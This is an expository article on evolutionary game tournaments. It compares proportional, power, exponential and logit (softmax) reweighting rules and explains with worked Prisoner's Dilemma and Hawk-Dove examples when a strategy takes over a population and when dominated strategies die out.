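# Softmax and replicator reweighting in evolutionary tournaments, and whether one strategy takes over

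## What is an evolutionary tournament, and what does it mean for a strategy to dominate?

An evolutionary tournament is a contest in which strategies play one another over many rounds, and the scores from each round determine how common each strategy is in the next. A strategy is a complete rule for playing a game, such as "always cooperate" or "copy the opponent's last move". In each round, the members of a population play matches, and strategies with high average scores then make up a larger share of the population, while those with low average scores make up a smaller share. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the part of evolutionary game theory that deals with change over time as game theory studied with the methods of population dynamics.

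The share of strategy i, written x_i, is the fraction of the population using it, and the shares sum to one. Shares can change without genetic inheritance. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, allowed individuals either to switch to strategies that are doing well or to have offspring who play as their parents did. A tournament organiser can also change the shares directly by applying a formula to the scores. In an ordinary round robin, by contrast, every entrant plays every other entrant, the highest average wins, and the field stays the same throughout.

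The idea came from biology. R. A. Fisher argued in 1930, without framing it as a game, that the sex ratio stays near one half because members of the rarer sex have more grandchildren on average. The biologists Maynard Smith and Price used games in *The logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to ask why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own species. They simulated contests between five fighting strategies and looked for one that no rare newcomer could displace. The mathematicians Taylor and Jonker then supplied equations for how each strategy's share changes from any starting mixture. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer round robin, and he held a second one with 62 entrants in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Tit for tat, a very simple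 program, won both.

### One round by hand

In Axelrod's game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points the row strategy earns against the column strategy, using Axelrod's values.

| Points to | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that half of a large population always cooperates, half always defects, and players meet at random, so that the chance of meeting a strategy equals its share. The payoff of a strategy, written u_i(x), is its average score against the population as currently composed:

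- Cooperate earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.
- Defect earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.
- The population average is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.25.

One simple reweighting rule multiplies each strategy's share by its payoff and divides by the population average. Cooperate's new share is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third, and Defect's is two thirds. Other rules can give different shares from the same scores, and some versions of this one add a constant, the background fitness, to every payoff. In the next round Cooperate earns 1 and Defect about 2.33, which leaves Cooperate with 18% of the population. Its share keeps shrinking in every later round. The population average drops from 2.25 to 1.89 and eventually towards 1, although a population of only cooperators would have earned 3 each. This happens because a strategy's share grows whenever it scores above the population average, even if that average is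 falling.

Defect's payoff fell from 3 to 2.33 between the two rounds because there were fewer cooperators to exploit. This is frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's payoff changes with its own share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it never changes the ranking, because Defect's payoff always exceeds Cooperate's by 1 + x_C, where x_C is the share of cooperators.

In the Hawk-Dove game, which strategy earns more depends on the mix of strategies in the population. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and loses C if hurt. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and splits the resource with another Dove. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk earns −1 on average against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. Each strategy therefore earns more than the other when it is rare.

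### Dominance, equilibrium and stability

Strategy A strictly dominates strategy B when A earns more than B whatever the opponents do. For example, Defect strictly dominates Cooperate because it earns 5 instead of 3 against Cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 against Defect. A mixture of strategies can also dominate. Suppose one strategy earns 5 against the first of two opponents and 0 against the second, and another earns 0 and 5. An even mixture of the two averages 2.5 against each opponent, so it strictly dominates a strategy that earns 2 against each.

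Strategy A weakly dominates strategy B if A never earns less than B and sometimes earns more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), both strategies earn 100 against B, while against A, A earns 1 and B earns 0. A weakly dominates B, but in a population where everyone plays B, each member earns 100 and none can gain by switching alone.

Such a situation is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is another, since a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. The definition allows switches that leave a player's payoff unchanged, and these can matter a great deal in a population. Suppose two players of A earn 2 each when they meet, and every other pairing earns 1 each. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, but a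 single newcomer playing A also earns 1, so selection doesn't remove it. Once a second A player arrives, the two sometimes meet and earn 2, and A spreads.

Maynard Smith and Price closed this gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, usually shortened to ESS. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of two things holds:

- S earns more against S than M does.
- S and M earn the same against S, and S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

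Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, and the second condition also protects it against newcomers that do as well against the residents as the residents do against each other. Defect meets the first condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Hawk-Dove, neither Hawk nor Dove alone is stable, but a mixture with a fraction V/C of Hawks is, which with the numbers above means half Hawks and half Doves. Doves get higher payoffs than Hawks when Hawks are more common than that, and Hawks get higher payoffs when they are less common. Some games have no ESS, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

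The definition of an ESS includes no rule for how shares change, so it doesn't determine whether a population reaches one. Taylor and Jonker proved that when shares change continuously, a population near an ESS moves back to it, given a mild technical condition. When shares change in separate rounds, as they do in a tournament, the population can overshoot the ESS and fail to settle.

### Three meanings of "dominant"

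A strategy can be called dominant in at least three senses. In game theory, a dominant strategy is a best reply to every opponent, which depends only on the payoff table. In a report on a tournament, the word often means the entry with the highest average score against a particular field in a round robin. In an evolutionary tournament, it tends to mean that a strategy's share of the population approaches one. Defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is dominant in all three senses, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

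Maynard Smith and Price's simulation has the numbers to pull them apart. Their animals took turns to fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of causing serious injury. Winning was worth 60 points, serious injury cost 100, a scratch cost 2, and a short contest earned up to 20 for the time saved. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Three of the five strategies are enough:

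- Mouse never fights dangerously, and retreats at once if the opponent does.
- Bully attacks dangerously if it moves first or if the opponent fights conventionally, falls back to conventional fighting when the opponent hits back, and flees after a second dangerous attack.
- Retaliator fights conventionally until the opponent attacks dangerously, then answers in kind.

| Average points to | against Mouse | against Bully | against Retaliator | against an even field |
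|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 25.8 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 44.5 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 38.4 |

No strategy here is dominant in the game theorist's sense. Bully is the best reply to Mouse, Retaliator is the best reply to Bully, and Mouse and Retaliator tie as best replies to Retaliator. Bully is the clear top scorer against an even field. (It also comes first against an even field of all five original strategies.) Starting from equal shares and applying the same reweighting rule as before, the population nevertheless goes like this:

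| Share after | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 round | 23.8% | 40.9% | 35.3% |
| 3 rounds | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| 5 rounds | 5.6% | 34.2% | 60.3% |
| 10 rounds | 2.7% | 3.5% | 93.8% |

Bully has a high average at first because it scores 80 points against each Mouse. As Bully spreads, Mice become scarcer, and it more often meets other Bullies and Retaliators, against which it scores much lower. By the second round, Retaliator already has the higher payoff, 40.5 to Bully's 40.2. Bully's share still grows in that round because its payoff is above the population average, but it then declines toward extinction.

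Retaliator ends at a little over 97%, and a small share of Mice persists. Once the Bullies have gone, nobody attacks, so a Mouse and a Retaliator behave identically and earn 29 each. Mouse is weakly dominated in this table, but that is not enough to eliminate it. If a Mouse earned 28.9 instead of 29 against a Retaliator, its share would shrink towards zero. The tie also means that Retaliator narrowly fails the formal test for an ESS, although Maynard Smith and Price counted it as one.

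Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), who studied the five-strategy game as a system of changing shares in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, pointed out that random fluctuations can let the number of remaining mice drift upwards in a population of Retaliators until aggressive strategies can return and the cycle starts again. With the three strategies above, aggressive strategies can return once mice pass about a quarter of the population, because a rare Bully then earns more than the 29 points everyone else earns. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman found that adjusting the payoffs of a four-strategy version so that Retaliator becomes properly stable also creates a second stable state, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Which of the two a population reaches then depends on where it starts.

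A round robin in effect measures payoffs once, with all strategies at equal shares, and a different field can give a different winner. The winner can also change by luck if some entries make random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original program code and ran that tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. They also concluded that the original field had been especially favourable to tit for tat.

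A strategy can lose to an opponent and still be the best reply to it. In the simulation, a Hawk always fights dangerously, and when it meets a Mouse, the Hawk gets 80 points and the Mouse 19.5. Mouse is still the best of the five possible replies to Hawk, because the other four strategies get into the fight and risk injury. Reweighting compares a strategy's payoff with the population average, so the opponent's score matters only as part of that average.

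This matters for skilled strategies, which beat the common strategies head to head but usually need more effort, computation or information to do so. A strategy can win nearly all its matches and still lose share if these demands reduce its payoff enough or if the matches it wins are not worth much. It can also do well only while it is rare, as a Hawk does among Doves, and so settle at a small share. Match results alone therefore don't determine whether one strategy takes over an evolutionary tournament or whether a skilled minority can last.

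## How does each reweighting rule turn payoffs into shares?

A reweighting rule is a formula that calculates next round's shares from this round's shares and payoffs. Four common rules appear below, with u_i for the payoff u_i(x), ū for the population's average payoff, exp(z) for e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and Σ for a sum over all strategies j.

- Proportional reweighting: new x_i = x_i × (C + u_i) / (C + ū)
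- Power reweighting: new x_i = x_i × u_i² / Σ x_j u_j²
- Exponential reweighting: new x_i = x_i × exp(βu_i) / Σ x_j exp(βu_j)
- Logit reweighting: new x_i = exp(βu_i) / Σ exp(βu_j)

The denominator of each formula only makes the shares sum to one. The constant C is the background fitness. With C = 0, proportional reweighting is the rule applied by hand to the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Power reweighting squares each strategy's payoff relative to the average, and other exponents work the same way. The last two rules use softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The selection strength β sets how sharply these rules respond to payoff differences. Its inverse is the softmax temperature, so a high temperature means weak selection.

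### The rules on the same numbers

Suppose 90% of a population always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 10% always defects. Cooperate earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and Defect earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The table shows Defect's share over two rounds, with payoffs recomputed between them.

| Rule | Defect at the start | after 1 round | after 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, C = 0 | 10% | 15.9% | 24.7% |
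| Proportional, C = 10 | 10% | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| Power (squared) | 10% | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 10% | 42.6% | 78.2% |
| Logit, β = 1 | 10% | 87.0% | 75.6% |

The odds of Defect, meaning its share divided by Cooperate's, start at one to nine. Proportional reweighting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the payoffs, 4.6 / 2.7 = 1.70. Adding a background fitness of 10 to each payoff lowers that ratio to 14.6 / 12.7 = 1.15, while squaring the original payoffs raises it to 2.90. Exponential reweighting multiplies the odds by exp(4.6 − 2.7) = 6.69, so it depends on the difference between the payoffs, not their ratio.

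Logit reweighting instead sets the odds of Defect against Cooperate to 6.69, whatever they were before, so Defect jumps from 10% to 87% in a single round. Defect then falls back to 75.6%, although it still earns more than Cooperate. With few cooperators left to exploit, the gap between the two payoffs has shrunk from 1.9 to 1.13, so the new odds are only exp(1.13) = 3.10. After a few more rounds Defect settles at 77.3%. Under exponential reweighting it passes 99% in the fifth round and keeps rising.

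### The old share

The two softmax rules look almost alike, and the only difference between the formulas is the old share x_i. To see how much depends on it, apply exponential reweighting twice. Strategy i's share is first multiplied by exp(β × its payoff in round one) and then by exp(β × its payoff in round two), which together make exp(β × the sum of the two payoffs). After any number of rounds, then:

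x_i is proportional to (starting share of i) × exp(β × total payoff of i so far)

In the example, Defect earned 4.60 and 3.30 in the two rounds and Cooperate earned 2.70 and 1.72. Their totals differ by 3.474, and exp(3.474) is 32.3. Multiplying Defect's starting odds of one to nine by 32.3 gives odds of 3.58 to one, or a share of 78.2%, as in the table. Exponential reweighting is therefore a softmax of cumulative payoff, weighted by the starting shares. Logit reweighting is a softmax of the latest payoff alone. If all strategies start with equal shares, the two rules agree after the first round and differ after the second.

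Exponential, proportional and power reweighting multiply each strategy's current share, so they never bring back a strategy that nobody uses. Under these rules, a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way, even though a single defector would earn 5 and each cooperator 3. Logit reweighting gives every strategy on the organiser's list a positive share in every round. With this rule and β = 1, a population of 100% cooperators would become 88% Defect one round later.

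The two rules also differ when strategies earn the same payoff. Exponential reweighting multiplies their shares by the same factor, so a ratio of nine to one stays nine to one. Logit reweighting immediately gives them equal shares. In the Mouse, Bully and Retaliator contest, the final population is nearly all Retaliators with a few tied Mice. Logit reweighting with β = 1 would make it half Mice and half Retaliators in the next round. A Bully earns about 46 points against this mix, so Bullies would return immediately.

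Logit reweighting favours rare strategies over common ones. If two strategies with equal payoffs have shares of 10% and 90%, the rare one grows fivefold while the common one nearly halves. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found the same advantage for rare strategies across a large family of "innovative" rules, which let players take up strategies nobody is using. Standard imitation rules don't give rare strategies this advantage, although some less standard ones do.

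The right formula depends on how players get their strategies. *A rather general model for games played in well-mixed populations*, a chapter on simulating these populations, separates imitative rules from direct ones. Under an imitative rule, a player considers copying another player, so more common strategies are considered more often. Under a direct rule, players choose from the list of strategies without looking at anyone else, so popularity has no direct influence. Exponential reweighting belongs with the imitative rules, as does inheritance from parent to offspring. Logit reweighting describes a population in which everyone chooses again from the full list each round. Any of the rules can be written without the old share. For example, the chapter includes a direct version of power reweighting, in which the exponent sets the intensity of selection.

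There is also a middle ground. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, describe learners who discount old payoffs, so that a payoff counts for less the further back it lies. In separate rounds, with a fraction λ of each strategy's accumulated score carried over from one round to the next, this works out as:

new x_i is proportional to x_i^λ × exp(βu_i)

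This rule is exponential reweighting when λ = 1 and logit reweighting when λ = 0. If strategies tie, any λ below 1 makes their shares approach equality, the logit result. With λ = 0.9, for example, a ten-to-one ratio between tied strategies falls to 7.9 to one after one round and 6.5 to one after two. Discounting also keeps the scores from growing without limit, so no share shrinks to zero.

Another way to soften logit reweighting is to let only part of the population choose again each round, while the others keep their strategies. The old shares then affect the new ones for a while. But the rest points stay the same, because the shares stop moving only when they match the softmax of the payoffs.

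### Entering a strategy twice

Suppose someone enters the same program in a tournament under two names. The copies play identically and earn the same payoffs, so it seems natural that together they should do as well as a single entry would.

Exponential reweighting meets this test. If two copies start with shares of 5% each, both grow by the same factor every round, so their combined share always equals that of a single entry starting at 10%. This requires the organiser to split the starting share between the copies. If every entry gets an equal share instead, two Cooperates and one Defect start at a third each, which gives cooperators 67% of the population instead of 50%. They get this advantage only at the start, but it can still matter in games where the starting mixture decides the outcome.

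Under logit reweighting, listing a strategy more than once gives it a larger combined share in every round, because each entry on the list has its own term exp(βu_i). With one Cooperate and one Defect on the list and β = 1, cooperators settle at 22.7% of the population. Listing Cooperate twice raises their combined share to 34.3%, and listing it ten times raises the share to 65.6%. The game is the same in all three cases, and Defect earns more than Cooperate in every round.

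Listing a strategy k times has the same effect as adding ln(k)/β points to its payoff, where ln is the natural logarithm. Listing it twice adds the equivalent of 0.69 points when β = 1 and 0.03 points when β = 20. So at high β, copying does little for a strategy that is clearly behind, but it still doubles the weight of one tied for the lead.

Entries don't need to be literal copies for this to happen. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applied logit reweighting with β = 20 to nine strategies written in ordinary English. Two of them had different texts but behaved identically. In one of the rest points they each held 16.8%, which together is about a third of the population and more than the 30% held by the largest single entry.

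Economists who model commuters with the logit formula have long called this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because the formula wrongly predicts that repainting half of the buses will win passengers from cars. A common fix, nested logit, sorts similar options into groups, then applies softmax first between groups and then within them. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024) uses this idea in a model of evolution in games, where players are more likely to compare their strategy with similar ones. The fix requires someone to decide in advance which strategies count as similar.

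### Changing the points

Adding the same number to every payoff leaves each player's best reply unchanged, but it changes the shares under proportional reweighting. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same as setting C = 10, and in the table Defect then grows from 10% to 11.3% instead of 15.9%. Subtracting points can make payoffs negative, which can produce impossible shares. In the Hawk-Dove game above, with 90% Hawks, a Hawk earns −0.7 on average and a Dove 0.1, for a population average of −0.62. Proportional reweighting with C = 0 would then give Hawks 102% of the next population and Doves −2%.

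The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's ratio rule, which is proportional reweighting without the old share, has the same two weaknesses. Adding a constant to every payoff can change the shares, and negative payoffs can produce negative shares. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give these as reasons to replace each payoff by its exponential. Adding a constant k to every payoff then multiplies each exp(βu_i) by exp(βk), which cancels in both softmax rules. Negative payoffs cause no trouble because exponentials are always positive.

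Multiplying every payoff by a constant doesn't change the shares under power reweighting or under proportional reweighting with C = 0, because the ratios between payoffs stay the same. Under proportional reweighting with a positive C, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving C. Under the softmax rules, it has the same effect as doubling β.

| Rule | Adding a constant to all payoffs | Multiplying all payoffs by k | Extra share for copies each round |
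|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, C = 0 | changes the result | no effect | no |
| Proportional, C > 0 | changes the result | same as dividing C by k | no |
| Power | changes the result | no effect | no |
| Exponential | no effect | same as multiplying β by k | no |
| Logit | no effect | same as multiplying β by k | yes |

The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the scores. With β = 1 and payoffs between 0 and 5, exponential reweighting took five rounds to bring Defect from 10% to 99%. In Maynard Smith and Price's contests, Bully scores 6.1 points more than Retaliator against an even field, so one round with β = 1 would multiply the ratio of Bully's share to Retaliator's by about 446. Likewise, if a match lasts 200 moves, using the total score instead of the average per move has the same effect as multiplying β by 200.

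### From rounds to the replicator equation

Proportional and exponential reweighting become the same rule when each round changes the shares only a little. For proportional reweighting, subtract the old share from the new one:

new x_i − x_i = x_i × (u_i − ū) / (C + ū)

Now let the background fitness be large, and write δ for 1/C. The right-hand side becomes δ × x_i × (u_i − ū) / (1 + δū). Think of δ as the length of time that one round represents. Dividing by δ gives the change per unit of time, and as δ shrinks towards zero the bottom of the fraction approaches one. What remains is the replicator equation:

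dx_i/dt = x_i × (u_i − ū)

In replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

For exponential reweighting, let β = δ. When δ is small, exp(δu_i) is close to 1 + δu_i and Σ x_j exp(δu_j) is close to 1 + δū, so the new share is approximately x_i × (1 + δu_i) / (1 + δū). This is the proportional formula again, so the same steps lead to the same equation. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) gives both derivations and a third, for a large population whose members copy better-scoring players with a probability proportional to the payoff gap.

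With 90% cooperators, ū = 2.89, and Defect's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.89) = 0.171 under the replicator equation. The table shows how quickly the rules converge, giving the change in Defect's share over one round, divided by δ.

| Step | Proportional, C = 1/δ | Exponential, β = δ | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 0.044 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.171 |
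| δ = 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| δ = 0.001 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

At δ = 1, proportional reweighting moves much more slowly than the replicator equation, and exponential reweighting moves much faster. The small-step limit doesn't predict how the rules behave with large steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that, with large steps, the exponential rule can fail to settle in games where the replicator equation always does.

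If each strategy's total payoff accumulates continuously and its share is always the softmax of those totals, differentiating the softmax formula gives exactly the replicator equation, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show in their paper on reinforcement. They also list other learning models that lead to the replicator equation. In one, a learner adds each payoff to the score of the strategy that earned it and picks strategies in proportion to their scores. The result differs from the replicator equation only in speed.

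Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of x_i/x_j changes at the rate u_i − u_j. The properties that come from multiplying the old share carry over, so absent strategies stay absent, strategies with equal payoffs keep their ratio, and copies of a strategy split its share. Logit reweighting gives every strategy on the list an equal share as β goes to zero, whatever the payoffs, so the replicator equation is not its small-step limit.

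### What β measures

In evolutionary models, β is the strength of selection. When one strategy scores one point more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(β), which is about 1.1 when β = 0.1 and about 148 when β = 5.

In the theory of choice, β is the precision with which people pick the better option. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace this idea to experiments in which subjects judged which of two lights was brighter. The subjects seldom erred when one light was much brighter, and they came close to guessing when the two were nearly equal. The model adds a random error to each option's true value, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve, then the logit formula gives the exact chance of choosing each option,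 with β equal to one divided by the scale of the errors. On this reading, 87% of players choose Defect in the table's logit row, and the other 13% either misjudged a gap of 1.9 points or had tastes or private reasons that the payoffs leave out.

In computer science, exponential reweighting is a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose quality becomes clear only over time. It is also called exponential weights, multiplicative weights or Hedge. Computer scientists read β as the learning rate, which sets how far one round's results shift the learner's weights. A high β means fast learning, but also overreaction to a single unusual round.

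Glass uses the logit formula under two of these readings in the same paper: selection pressure in an evolving population, and people deciding which strategy to submit. In the second reading, β is the weight of the payoffs people share relative to their individual reasons. The equations and resulting shares are the same in both.

The two softmax rules, exponential and logit reweighting, respond differently to β. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exponential reweighting takes Defect towards 100% for any positive β, and β changes only how long this takes. Defect's share rises from 10% to 99% in five rounds when β = 1 and in about 53 when β = 0.1. Under logit reweighting, β changes the final shares. Cooperators settle at 46.3% when β = 0.1, at 22.7% when β = 1 and at 0.6% when β = 5.

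### Rest points of logit reweighting

A population is at a rest point of logit reweighting when the softmax of its payoffs gives back the shares that produced those payoffs. In the example with β = 1, Defect scores 1.227 points more than Cooperate when 22.7% of the population cooperates, and softmax turns that gap back into a 22.7% share of cooperators.

Game theorists arrived at the same condition by studying imperfect players. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the best replies of a Nash equilibrium with noisy ones, so that each player tends to choose strategies with higher payoffs but sometimes chooses others. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds this way to the other players' probabilities. When the noise has the logit form and all players come from one population, its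 equations are the same as those of a logit rest point, which is therefore also called a logit equilibrium.

Softmax always has at least one rest point, where next round's shares equal this round's. With two strategies, this can be seen by plotting next round's share of cooperators against this round's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 1, the curve starts at 26.9% when there are no cooperators and ends at 11.9% when everyone cooperates. It is continuous, starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. For more strategies, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous rule sending a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The set of all possible shares is closed, bounded and convex, and softmax is a continuous rule that sends it into itself.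 Since softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, every strategy on the list is present at a rest point.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one rest point, or that repeated rounds will reach one. In a game where two players earn 1 each if they choose the same strategy and 0 otherwise, the only logit rest point is an even split when β is 2 or less. When β = 3, there are three rest points, with the first strategy's share at 7%, 50% or 93%. The share moves to 93% if it starts above one half and to 7% if it starts below.

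Some changes to the model leave only one rest point. Osawa (2026) combined logit noise with players who judge the strategies from a small sample of k opponents. If, in a game like this one, one strategy is the better reply whenever at least 1/k of opponents use it, the equilibrium is unique. As the logit noise vanishes, that equilibrium approaches the state in which everybody uses the less risky strategy.

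McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as β grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. At moderate β, logit and Nash equilibria can be far apart. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a sum for lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is the lowest claim allowed. Goeree and colleagues point out in their 2005 paper that for some sizes of the bonus, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the weight on the highest claims.

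## Does a strictly better strategy always take over, and do worse ones always die out?

In the simplest case, two strategies have payoffs that never change. Suppose one always earns 3 points and the other 2.5, a gap of d = 0.5, and the better one starts with 1% of the population. Exponential reweighting multiplies its odds by exp(βd) every round. With β = 1 that factor is 1.65, so the better strategy passes half of the population in round 10 and 99% in round 19. The time it takes to get from any starting odds to any target is:

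rounds = (ln of target odds − ln of starting odds) / (βd)

The starting share has little effect on how long a takeover takes, because the time depends on the share only through a logarithm. A strategy that starts at one in a million passes half the population in round 28. The gap matters much more, since halving it doubles the time. With a gap of 0.01 points, the strategy that starts at 1% needs 460 rounds to reach half.

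| Rule, payoffs 3 and 2.5 | Passes 50% in round | Passes 99% in round |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 92 | 184 |
| Power (squared) | 13 | 26 |
| Proportional, C = 0 | 26 | 51 |
| Proportional, C = 10 | 118 | 235 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 1 | never |

Under logit reweighting, the better strategy jumps to 62.2% in the first round and stays there. The worse strategy permanently keeps a share of 1/(1 + exp(βd)), or 37.8%. Its share would fall below 1% only if β were at least 9.2. Adding competitors lowers the better strategy's share. If ten strategies each earn 2.5 and one earns 3, logit reweighting with β = 1 gives the best strategy 14.2% of the population and each of the others 8.6%.

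Rules that partly forget the old share fall in between. When each round keeps a fraction λ of the accumulated scores, the worse strategy settles at a share of 1/(1 + exp(βd/(1 − λ))). With λ = 0.9, β = 1 and d = 0.5, that is 0.7%. So even slight forgetting leaves the worse strategy with a permanent, though possibly very small, share.

### Strict dominance under exponential reweighting

In most games, the payoff gap between two strategies changes as the population changes. If A strictly dominates B, A always earns more than B by at least some fixed ε > 0, because payoffs vary continuously over a closed and bounded set of possible shares. Exponential reweighting therefore multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by at least exp(βε) every round, and B dies out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Defect always earns at least one point more than Cooperate, so with β = 1 the ratio of their shares grows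 at least 2.7-fold per round.

This argument requires A to be in the population at the start, since exponential reweighting never introduces a missing strategy. B's share relative to A's then goes to zero, but A may not take over, because a third strategy may drive out both. If A strictly dominates every other strategy in the population, it is certain to take over.

When a mixture dominates B, no single strategy needs to beat B in every round, so the odds against any one of them can move either way. The proof instead tracks a weighted sum of logarithms. Let the mixture give weight p_j to strategy j, and let it earn at least ε more than B against every population. Define:

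W = Σ p_j ln x_j − ln x_B

In each round, exponential reweighting adds βu_j to the logarithm of strategy j's share, then subtracts the same number from every logarithm so that the shares sum to one. The subtracted number cancels in W because the weights p_j also sum to one, so W changes by β(Σ p_j u_j − u_B). This change is at least βε, so W grows without limit. No share exceeds one, so each ln x_j is at most zero and ln x_B is at most −W. After n rounds, B's share is therefore at most a constant times exp(−βεn), which shrinks towards zero. The constant depends on the starting shares.

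Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, uses this sum to prove the same result for the replicator equation and a wider family of continuous-time rules. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend it by showing that a learner who uses the softmax of cumulative payoffs stops playing dominated strategies whatever the other players do. If everyone learns this way, the process continues in stages. Once the dominated strategies are nearly gone, a strategy that did well only against them may become dominated, and then it dies out too.

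The speed of elimination depends on the rule that turns totals into shares. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also study learners who replace softmax with projection, which picks the valid set of shares closest to the totals. Under projection, dominated strategies disappear completely after a finite time. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2.5, four separate rounds of projection would raise the better strategy's share from 1% to 26%, 51%, 76% and then 100%.

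A single strategy can also dominate a mixture. In an example from Viossat, the first two strategies each earn 3 against themselves and 0 against anything else, while the third earns 2 against either of them and 1 against itself. An even mixture of the first two earns 1.5 against each of them and 0 against the third, so the third strategy dominates it. The third strategy does not dominate either component alone, and a population using only the first strategy is a Nash equilibrium. But the weighted sum shows that under exponential reweighting the product of the first two shares goes to zero, so those two strategies can't both survive.

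### Viossat's criterion

Proportional and power reweighting also eliminate any strategy that a single other strategy strictly dominates, because the dominating strategy gets a larger multiplier every round. They can fail to eliminate a strategy that is strictly dominated only by a mixture of other strategies.

In the example from the first section, one specialist earns 5 against one kind of opponent and 0 against another, a second specialist earns 0 and 5, and a generalist earns 2 against both. An even mixture of the specialists earns 2.5 against either kind, so it dominates the generalist. If the two kinds of opponent take turns, exponential reweighting multiplies each specialist's weight by exp(5β) and the generalist's by exp(4β) every two rounds, so the generalist dies out.

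Over the same two rounds, proportional reweighting with C = 1 multiplies each specialist's weight by 6 × 1 = 6 and the generalist's by 3 × 3 = 9. The generalist's weight therefore grows by 50% relative to each specialist's every two rounds, and it takes over. With C = 10, the multipliers are 15 × 10 = 150 for each specialist and 12 × 12 = 144 for the generalist, so the generalist dies out. The generalist takes over when C is below 4 and dies out when C is above 4.

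Proportional reweighting multiplies payoffs over time, so a strategy with uneven payoffs grows less than one with steady payoffs and the same total. A payoff near zero in one round can wipe out the gains of several good rounds. Exponential reweighting adds payoffs up, so only their total matters.

Viossat gives a general test for rules that multiply each share by C + f(u), where f turns payoffs into fitness, and then rescale. Such a rule eliminates every pure strategy strictly dominated by a mixture if and only if ln(C + f) is increasing and convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. It eliminates every mixture strictly dominated by a pure strategy if and only if ln(C + f) is increasing and concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Eliminating a mixture means that, in the long run, at least one of its component strategies is always close to extinction.

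| Rule | Logarithm of the multiplier | If one strategy strictly dominates it | If only a mixture does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | βu, a straight line | dies out | dies out |
| Proportional | ln(C + u), concave | dies out | can survive |
| Power (squared) | 2 ln u, concave | dies out | can survive |
| Logit | not covered, since the old share has no effect | keeps a share | keeps a share |

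Only a straight line is both convex and concave, and if ln(C + f) is a straight line, the multiplier is an exponential of the payoff. Exponential reweighting is therefore the only rule of this form that eliminates dominated strategies of both kinds in every game. Payne and Alloui-Cros used power reweighting with squared payoffs in their tournaments of language models, but changing the exponent doesn't help, because it only multiplies the logarithm by a constant.

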